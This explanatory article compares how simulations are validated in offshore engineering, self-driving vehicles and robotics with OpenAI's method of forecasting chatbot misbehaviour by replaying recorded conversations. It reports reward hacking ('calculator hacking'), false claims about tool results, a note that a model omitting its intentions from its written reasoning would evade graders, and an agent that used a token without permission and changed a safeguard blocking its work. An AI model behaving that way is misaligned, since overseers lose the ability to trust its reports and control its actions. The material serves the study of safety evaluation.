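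A physical test of such a wall could have exposed the faulty strength formula, and so could a better computer model. The Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that Norwegian Contractors commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections after the accident, which confirmed the cause. Collins and Vecchio also analysed the wall with a more realistic model of reinforced concrete, developed at the University of Toronto from experiments there. Their first run predicted failure at 62 metres. In V&V 20's terms, E was −3 metres for their model and +55 metres for the code. They already knew how the wall had failed, but they had not built their model to fit this accident, so the match is more convincing than if they had calibrated the model to it.

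Lowering the base into the fjord was also a full-scale test. It was demanding because the structure sits about 20 metres deeper when the deck goes on than in service. The test revealed the error before anyone lived on the platform, but it destroyed the base.

Collins and colleagues note that "expensive and very formal" quality procedures missed the errors that led to the accident, and Statoil found that few people had independently evaluated the results. Norwegian Contractors had built this type of platform before, and the design software came from those earlier projects. Someone using DNV's later matrix might well have rated the uncertainty as low because of that record, even though it revealed nothing about this particular wall. The lower rating would have reduced the required confidence from "not trusted" to level 3.

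The engineers designed the replacement using the hand calculations they had relied on 20 years earlier, and they finished designing the whole structure before the new computer results were ready. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), a SINTEF paper, called for better teaching of structural mechanics and for commercial software that automatically warns users about the risk of errors.

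### DNV's practice for AI

DNV-RP-0513 covers only models built from physical principles, such as the equations for a hose or a concrete wall. DNV has a separate practice, DNV-RP-0671, for systems that contain AI. The current edition, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), keeps much of DNV's approach to physical equipment. Engineers state what the system must do, collect evidence, and explain why the evidence supports the claim. They check most where the uncertainty and the possible harm are greatest.

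DNV's *AssuranceOps* gives the example of a ship that uses AI to recognise obstacles. The main claim, that the ship can navigate safely in fog, depends on two narrower claims, that the vision model works in poor visibility and that the navigation system stays reliable in those conditions. The evidence could include test results, simulated voyages and records of real voyages. Dividing the claim makes it easier to see which part lacks support, just as assessing the hull and the mooring lines separately shows what a basin test has left unchecked.

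The practice also requires engineers to consider the people and equipment around the AI. An accurate vision model may still contribute to a collision if the crew rely on it too heavily. Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, a summary of the practice, adds that the effect of an AI component depends on its authority and how far it can act without supervision. ABS's influence score reflects a similar concern. DNV does not assume more human control is always safer, because an AI component may do some tasks better than a person.

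The largest addition is the need to repeat the assurance. The physics of a concrete wall stays the same from year to year, but developers retrain AI systems, and the data those systems receive can change. DNV (2023) argued that a conventional certificate, normally valid for three to five years, "could be invalidated with each collected data point". That is true of a system that learns continuously but overstated for a model whose weights stay fixed between updates. New users or tools can still take a fixed model outside the conditions in which it was tested. DNV therefore wants developers to review the evidence after every relevant change and to keep monitoring the system in use.

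DNV-RP-0513, the practice for physical models, includes an assessment of the supplier, but DNV-RP-0671, the practice for AI, excludes the management systems and work processes of the organisations involved. A customer therefore has to find out in some other way whether an AI developer tests carefully.

DNV-RP-0671 also leaves each project to develop its own requirements for the system. For a vision model, these could include a maximum share of missed obstacles, which engineers can measure both in simulation and at sea. A comparable measure is harder to define for a general-purpose chatbot. The closest equivalent to E is the difference between the forecast rate of some unwanted behaviour and the rate after release. Subsea engineers can take measurements in a basin or a pressure chamber before deployment, but chatbot developers can measure this difference only by monitoring the system once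 people are using it.

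## Simulation tests of self-driving vehicles and robots

Developers of self-driving vehicles and robots, unlike chatbot developers, can check a simulation against reality before release. They train the control software on examples, but the machine's surroundings obey known physics, and engineers can run the real machine on a test track or laboratory bench.

### The parts of a driving simulator

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, lists the models that a driving simulator can contain. A vehicle model covers steering, braking and the powertrain. Sensor models reproduce the signals of cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. An environment model contains the road network, weather and other road users.

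These models run in a loop with the driving software, as in a hardware-in-the-loop test. The sensor models supply images and distance readings, the software steers or brakes, and the other two models move the car and everyone around it.

The vehicle model has the firmest basis. Once the brakes grip, for example, a car stops in roughly this distance:

braking distance = v² ÷ (2 × μ × g)

Here v is the speed, μ is the friction between tyre and road, and g is gravitational acceleration. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 12 metres to stop if μ is 0.8, a typical value for dry asphalt, and about 25 metres if μ is 0.4. Engineers can check both distances on a test track in an afternoon.

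The physics of light and radio waves is just as well known, but simulating it fully would require knowing the shape and reflectivity of every surface in the street. Engineers therefore simplify the scene, and a learned vision system may react to a missing reflection that a person would not notice.

There are no reliable equations for predicting what other road users will do, such as when a pedestrian will step off the kerb or whether a driver will let another car merge. One solution is to replay recorded traffic, which the regulation calls open-loop testing. The recorded people behave realistically, but they cannot respond to the car under test. If that car brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the driver behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down.

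In closed-loop testing, simulated road users respond to the vehicle being tested. Engineers either write rules for their behaviour, such as how speed and the gap ahead determine acceleration, or train a model of it on recordings. The test result depends on the simulated behaviour. If the simulated drivers always make room, every merge looks safe, and if they never do, a cautious car may wait at the junction indefinitely. The regulation lists "road user interaction" as part of the environment model but does not prescribe a particular way to check it.

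### What regulators ask of a simulation

Before a manufacturer can use simulated tests as evidence for approval in the EU, the simulation has to pass a credibility assessment. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

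The manufacturer has to verify and validate the simulation much as offshore engineers do, find the inputs that affect the result most, and add a safety margin where the combined uncertainty is large. It must also store each version of the simulator that produced evidence and be able to repeat any run exactly, even one with random events. The result is a validity range, or "envelope", within which the manufacturer may use the simulation.

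To compare the simulation with reality, engineers might move a pedestrian dummy across a test track at 5 km/h and simulate the same crossing. The regulation's suggested measures include the detection rate, the car's position and speed over time, and when it starts to brake. If the simulated car brakes 0.2 seconds earlier than the real one at 50 km/h, the real car travels almost 3 metres further before braking.

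The regulation does not specify whether such an error is acceptable. The manufacturer chooses the measures and thresholds and must justify them for the purpose of the test. The approval authority must assess the documents and may also run physical tests of the simulator. The manufacturer must also choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator will "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". This requirement is probably impossible to meet in full, because no set of comparisons can guarantee how the simulator will perform in other scenarios.

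The stronger safeguard is that approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, except any that do not apply to the vehicle's intended conditions. On a track, the vehicle must keep its lane for at least five minutes, stop for pedestrians and cyclists, respond to a car that cuts in, and avoid an obstacle that appears when the vehicle ahead swerves. On public roads, it must handle junctions, roundabouts, traffic signs and roadworks. Unlike regulators of blowout preventers, who cannot demand a test in a flowing well, vehicle regulators can demand real tests of most ordinary situations and some dangerous ones.

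After approval, the manufacturer must report every year on the vehicle's performance and show that it is consistent with the safety assessment made before the vehicle went on sale, which provides a check on both the assessment and the vehicle.

EU rules have so far limited self-driving vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The regulation left the credibility assessment for simulations unchanged. The Commission is therefore relaxing the limit first where speeds are low and a physical test can reproduce most of the operating conditions.

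The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. The proposal required validation through virtual, track and real-world testing, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules (*ADS*, 2026).

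The rules exist in two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to two separate agreements. Adoption does not make the global version binding on drivers or manufacturers anywhere. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country then starts its own process to incorporate all or part of that version, and can notify the UN if it decides not to.

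The UN approach depends less on fixed tests than the EU regulation does. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.

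That makes the independence of the authority's own tests more important. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance that would let authorities run their confirmatory tests in simulation, within the simulator's scope. If an authority used the manufacturer's simulator, the same error could affect both the manufacturer's evidence and the authority's check on it. The UN working group was still reviewing the guidance in September.

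### Robots in a generated video

In robotics, a policy is the software that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A conventional simulator for testing a policy needs a three-dimensional model of every object, along with its weight and friction, and is poor at simulating cloth, liquids and other things that change shape. Some researchers now use a video generator instead.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's simulator. The company further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on recordings of robots. The resulting model receives the current view from the robot's four cameras and the arm positions its control policy has planned, then generates the frames that should follow. The policy plans its next movements from those frames, so the test runs in a closed loop without a robot.

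The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions contained typing errors or were in Spanish. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. The team then repeated the tests on real robots. The whole project included more than 1,600 real trials.

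The video model ranked the eight versions correctly, but the success rates it predicted were too low. The team also used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle to the scenes. In both the generated and the real tests, soft toys lowered the best version's success rate the least and unfamiliar objects lowered it the most. Across these changes, the correlation between generated and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven.

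Some of the errors were obvious, such as a new object appearing from nowhere in one video while the gripper was touching something else. Contact with small objects was a general weakness. The team lists episodes longer than a minute as a future goal.

The video model was more useful for finding dangerous behaviour. In one simulated scene, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop that still had scissors on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. The team doesn't report how many predicted hazards failed to appear in reality, so the examples show that the method can find real problems, but not how often it raises false alarms.

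A video generator has no explicit equation for the force on a gripper, so engineers cannot compare a computed force with a hand calculation, as they could for Sleipner A. Nearly all their trust in a video model has to come from comparisons with real trials.

Later studies report closer agreement between simulated and real results. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a learned simulator to repeat the tests of RoboArena, a public ranking of policies on real robots. For eight policies, the correlation was 0.989 for scores and 0.970 for rankings. The tests took 100 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, and a language model judged success. Agreement improved with more trials. *WorldComposer* (2026), which generates scenes for a simulator, reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks, and its simulated success rates were also close to the real ones.

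Simulators err in different directions. DeepMind's underestimated policies' real-world performance, whereas the one in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) slightly overestimated it. Developers therefore cannot apply a standard correction to simulated results and have to measure the error of their own simulator.

### Ranking policies and predicting success rates

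A simulator can rank policies correctly and still be badly wrong about how often each one succeeds. The invented figures below give four policies' percentage success rates in reality and in two simulators.

| | Real | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Policy 2 | 62 | 31 | 60 |
| Policy 3 | 60 | 30 | 62 |
| Policy 4 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Correlation with reality | | 1.00 | 0.995 |
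| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mean bias error (percentage points) | | −30 | 0 |

Simulator A halves every success rate, but the correlation is still perfect because it measures only whether the points lie on a rising straight line. Simulator B gets the rates almost exactly right but swaps the order of policies 2 and 3.

*SimFoundry* (2026) points out that a correlation does not directly measure ranking, and like several other robot studies it also uses the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, researchers find the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of them. They then average these differences over all the policies. Simulator B misorders two of the four policies, whose real success rates differ by two percentage points, so its score is 0.01. Swapping policies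 1 and 4 would give a much higher, and therefore worse, score.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, also reports the mean bias error, which is the simulated success rate minus the real one, averaged over several tests. Each difference is the comparison error E from the offshore engineers' method.

The right measure depends on the decision. A developer can use Simulator A to choose the best of four policies despite its large bias, but a developer who has promised a customer 75 per cent success would wrongly reject policy 1 if they relied on it. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) gives an example of the first kind of decision. For one policy that packs toys, success peaked after 5,000 training steps and fell sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and in reality. Developers could therefore use the simulator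 to choose which version to keep, even though its success rates for some other policies were inaccurate.

The real-world measurements are uncertain too. That study used 16 to 27 trials for each version of a policy. If a policy's true success rate is 60 per cent, 20 trials will typically give a result between about 40 and 80 per cent. Chance can easily reverse the ranking of two policies, so some disagreement between a simulator and a small real-world test is inevitable.

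### Correcting a simulation with real trials

Developers who need the success rate itself can use a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots. Researchers first run n tests twice, once in reality and once in simulation with the same object and starting position. They then run N further tests in simulation only. The estimate is:

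estimated success rate = average of the N simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs

Suppose that a robot succeeds in 700 of 1,000 simulated tests, or 70 per cent. The researchers also run 50 paired tests:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Real failure | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 50 |

In these pairs, the robot succeeds 60 per cent of the time in reality and 72 per cent in simulation. The simulated rate is 12 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 12, or 58 per cent.

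The benefit is in the precision. The real trials alone would give 60 per cent with a margin of error of about 13.6 points at 95 per cent confidence. For the corrected estimate, the margin depends mainly on how much the differences within the pairs vary:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of differences ÷ n + variance of simulated results ÷ N)

The simulated and real results agree in 40 of the 50 pairs, so the differences have a variance of only 0.186, compared with 0.24 for the real results. This shrinks the margin of error to about 12.3 points. Reaching that precision with real trials alone would have taken about 61 tests, so the simulation saves 11. Running a million simulations instead of 1,000 would only reduce the margin to 11.9 points, because the uncertainty from the 50 pairs would remain.

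A poor simulator makes the estimate worse. If simulated successes were unrelated to real ones, the differences between them would contain the random variation of both, and the margin would grow to about 19 points. When simulated and real results vary by the same amount, the correction helps only if their correlation exceeds 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with a real robot arm. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a three-dimensional model of each from a photograph. They tested how well one policy, trained only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, handled other objects. They scored each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. They used 60 paired objects at a time, tested both on the real arm and in simulation, and up to 700 more in simulation only.

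| Policy and test | Correlation between simulated and real scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five starting positions | 0.72 | over 25 per cent |
| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20 per cent |
| General-purpose policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows describe the same policy, robot and simulator, except that one omits the fourth starting position, which was hard both in simulation and in reality. Most of the correlation of 0.59 therefore came from the simulator correctly identifying one difficult position. Among the three easier positions, it could not predict which objects would be difficult.

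These correlations are lower than the 0.989 in *RoboWorld* partly because they measure how well a simulator predicts a single policy's results on individual objects, which is harder than predicting averages. *RoboWorld* compares average scores for eight policies, so luck and small errors largely cancel out. The correction depends on the object-level predictions, and a simulator that ranks policies well may not provide them.

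The method's statistical guarantee also requires the paired tests and the extra simulations to be random samples of the same conditions. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this requirement because their extra objects came from online libraries. They removed objects that had no real counterpart, but the guarantee still depends on the remaining objects being similar enough to the real ones. A carmaker would have the same problem if it ran all its paired tests on dry roads and its extra simulations in snow. The correction would remove the simulator's average error on dry roads, which might be quite different from its error in snow.

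## Forecasting a chatbot's behaviour from recorded conversations

A chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on what people type to it, which no equation predicts. But a company that already runs a chatbot has records of what people typed to the previous model, and it can test a new model on those messages.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls this method deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it with conversations from four releases in the company's GPT-5 series.

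### From a recorded message to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each one, they keep the conversation through that message and discard everything after it, including GPT-5.2's reply. GPT-5.4 then writes a new reply. The earlier conversation is unchanged, so a real person wrote every request in it.

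An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list. The team adds any that matter and writes fixed instructions for a grader, a language model that decides whether a reply shows a given kind of misbehaviour. If the grader flags 20 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After the release, the team runs the same grader on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compares the two rates.

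The recorded user cannot react to the new model, just as replayed traffic in a driving simulator cannot react to the driver. Stopping after one reply avoids using later user messages that respond to something the new model never wrote, but it also misses any problems that build up over several exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

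The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They removed personal identifiers and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover all ChatGPT use.

The team tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

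The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on 20 April and looked at the real rates the next day. These later forecasts, which are the main ones, therefore came after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence because they were retrospective, and the team could have known the answers while developing the method.

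### The direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Those prompts cover nine of the categories, which gives 27 changes to forecast over three new releases.

In 13 of the 27 changes, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of these (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so for 7 (54 per cent). Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right about 20 and the difficult prompts about 16.

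Difficult prompts can give a misleading picture of how a model's behaviour will change in real use, as they did for help with violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 failed 2.9 per cent of these prompts, compared with 2.1 per cent for GPT-5.2, but in real use the failure rate fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies. The simulation correctly predicted a fall. A model's results on a collection of past failures may be a poor guide to how it handles the mixture of requests it receives every day.

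Part of the gap between 92 and 54 per cent comes from the extremism category. No model failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change for any of the three releases, and the team counted all three predictions as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. A test too easy to detect a change is defective, but OpenAI could fix that by writing harder prompts.

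Before release, a developer also cannot know which changes will turn out to be large, only which ones the simulation predicts will be. Judging by the published rates, the simulation predicted 12 changes of at least 1.5-fold in these nine categories, and 10 went in the predicted direction. That is a good record for a warning system, though only four of the 12 predictions were for GPT-5.4, where the team had not seen the outcomes.

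### The rate itself

Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
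| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. False reports about tools more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5 per cent of the new rate.

Across all 20 categories and three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a twofold error counts the same whether the behaviour is rare or common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the median error as 1.5-fold. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with the median error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

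Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because some behaviours are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both methods. The correlation shows that the simulation puts each behaviour in roughly the right range, which OpenAI could have done without a simulation.

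Williams and colleagues tested this directly. Their first registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the assumption that nothing changes. They scored each forecast with a penalty:

penalty = −[r × ln p + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and r is the real rate, both as fractions of all replies. The penalty is smallest when p equals r, and it grows quickly if a forecaster wrongly calls something very rare.

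The simulation had the smaller penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly larger. The hypothesis failed because the p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

Three categories largely determined the average. The simulation had a large advantage on false reports about tools, but a slightly larger disadvantage on fabricated facts. It also did much worse on calculator hacking, though it would have been marginally behind on average even without that category.

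After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found that they had made two mistakes, both of which favoured the simulation. They had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which put the simulation slightly ahead of the no-change assumption, though chance could explain the difference. The other mistake weakened the difficult prompts. After they corrected it, the simulation still gave better estimates of the rates than the prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). They say this result should not count as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

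Assuming no change works well when successive models behave alike, but it can never predict a change. The simulation came closer to the real rate than that assumption did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The larger changes matter more to a company deciding whether to release a model, so the method can be worth running even though it failed its main test.

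### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a kind of deception that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browsing tool to do a calculation, then behaves as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in training through a shortcut its developers did not intend.

Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from this period. Their automated audit found it in simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so OpenAI could have discovered the problem before release. None of the usual tests looked for it, and prompts written to provoke known faults would probably have missed it, but it could appear in the new model's replies to ordinary requests.

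The one success with calculator hacking is encouraging but weak evidence, since it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour and the team ran the audit after the fact. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. The team concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 replies per 100,000, assuming that the audit always catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. The calculator hacking result is not enough to establish that assumption.

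The simulation was much worse at forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would do it. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Anyone relying on the forecast would have expected a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

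### Environment mismatch and changed conversations

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real ChatGPT, for example in how a browsing tool responds. It can also go wrong because people start having different conversations once the new model is out. The researchers separated these two causes after the release by running another simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

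real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate on own conversations) × (rate on own conversations ÷ forecast)

The first ratio measures environment mismatch, because both rates come from the same model and the same kind of conversation. The second measures the effect of changed conversations, because both rates come from the same simulated environment. The two errors can cancel. For example, if the real rate were 20, the rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations 10 and the forecast 20, each ratio would be off by a factor of two, but the forecast would match the real rate.

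With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, where the total error was 21-fold, the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had generated the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation.

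Changes in users' conversations mattered less here, but all four releases came within about seven months and had fairly similar features. Rates often varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI adjusting its systems. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations, because these should resemble the next model's conversations more closely than older ones do.

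This split resembles ASME's distinction between model error and input error. Here the recorded conversations are the inputs, and the simulated ChatGPT environment takes the place of the physics. The AI model is the real one, like the control computer in a hardware-in-the-loop test. Running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations is like rerunning ASME's simulation of a ball with the exact speed and angle of a real launch. If the simulated ball still lands in the wrong place, the error comes from something other than the launch figures.

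The comparison does not hold for the inputs. ASME's engineers could estimate in advance how much the launch speed might vary, but OpenAI could measure the change in conversations only once GPT-5.4 was in use. Unlike a concrete platform, which does not affect the waves, a new model can also change its own inputs, because people who find that it searches the web well will ask it to search more often.

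Environment mismatch is easier to measure before a release, because a developer can simulate the old model on its own conversations and compare the result with its known rates. For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 56.0. The forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 was likely to be too low in the same proportion. Scaling the old real rate by the simulated change gives:

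56.0 × (36.5 ÷ 37.6) = 54.4

The real rate was 63.4, much closer to the scaled forecast than to the original. Across the nine categories with published figures for both simulations, scaling reduces the median error from about 1.5-fold to about 1.25-fold, but the sample is small and some forecasts got worse. Scaling also assumes that the simulation's error is the same for both models, an assumption similar to the one behind the robot researchers' correction.

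Neither part of the split includes the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses about half of all false reports about tools in both the simulation and real use, the two rates will still agree. An accurate forecast therefore predicts only what the grader will count. For several kinds of dishonesty, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, so a model that left its intentions out of that text would be harder to catch.

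### What outside evaluators can do

OpenAI does not share its users' conversations, so academics and government institutes cannot repeat this study. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, in which people used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to have the text published. The researchers had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

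The results were less accurate but still informative. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's own recent conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in a given category 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and found that 95 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could therefore distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but often could not tell whether a behaviour's rate had doubled.

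GPT-5.1 even engaged in calculator hacking when given WildChat conversations, at a rate similar to that in real use. But forecasts from WildChat were generally poor for the six categories most closely connected with agents and tools, where errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. The conversations are old and short. About two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting.

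Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full written reasoning either. In the three-model test, hiding it from the grader increased the average error for the dishonesty categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that chance could explain. In the larger test, hiding it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. It is hard to judge whether a model hid its doubts without seeing the reasoning that would show them.

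Researchers can also use a public dataset to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

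Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to interpret this agreement. Everyday conversations may reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rarer dangers. They also acknowledge that the judge, an OpenAI model, might favour other OpenAI models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it too was an OpenAI model.

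Outside evaluators would struggle most to check the forecasts. Anyone can run WildChat through a released model, but OpenAI could calculate the error only because it had the real rates. Sheahan and Carroll did not have those rates for other companies' models, and WildChat may suit those models less well because it was collected from ChatGPT users. An outsider would also need early access to a model to make a forecast before its release.

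The testers of Maersk's blowout preventer also needed confidential information, and a non-disclosure agreement gave them access to GE's designs. Users' private conversations are harder to share. Sheahan and Carroll want AI developers to check newer public datasets against their own private records. Those datasets would need to include long tasks that involve tools, and their contributors would need to consent.

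### Use in later releases

OpenAI began publishing estimates of this kind before the study was complete. The company's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on that model, calls the method "still experimental" and acknowledges "sometimes significant biases". It suggests, for example, that removing personal details from conversations may have led the grader to report fabricated facts where there were none.

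OpenAI was more confident in its forecasts in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published that July. It simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations and found a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content, which suggests that the environment had improved. It then compared the simulated rates of the old and new models, as in the harassment example, to remove errors common to both. Sol, the main GPT-5.6 model, appeared likely to produce about 40 per cent more disallowed sexual content, up from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and about 40 per cent fewer harmful replies about mental health.

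OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10 per cent of the time, and made no allowance for testing many categories. It should expect about one false alarm for every ten categories with no real change. The sexual content forecast would be a useful test of the method, because results on the difficult prompts differed slightly in the opposite direction. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.2 per cent of them and GPT-5.5 failed 5.6 per cent.

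The value of such a forecast depends on someone checking it later. An online version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". But OpenAI could not fairly score its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed its simulation too much. In April it forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies. In July it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant difference between the two models, so most of the drop probably came from the new measurement method.

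OpenAI said it would prioritise making such checks possible. An AI developer could keep its old simulators, as EU rules require carmakers to do, and run the old grader alongside the new one until the old forecasts have been scored.

No outside group appears to have replicated the study. The closest work comes from the digital bank Nubank, which tests AI customer service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), running 100 test conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses the simulation to reject bad candidates but still relies on results with live customers to decide what to deploy.

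OpenAI has moved on to agents, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulating 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In some of the flagged cases, Astra had used a password-like token without permission or changed a safeguard that blocked its work. An agent takes many actions before it replies, so the simulation needs a believable result for each action as well as the recorded messages.

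## Simulated tools and environments for AI agents

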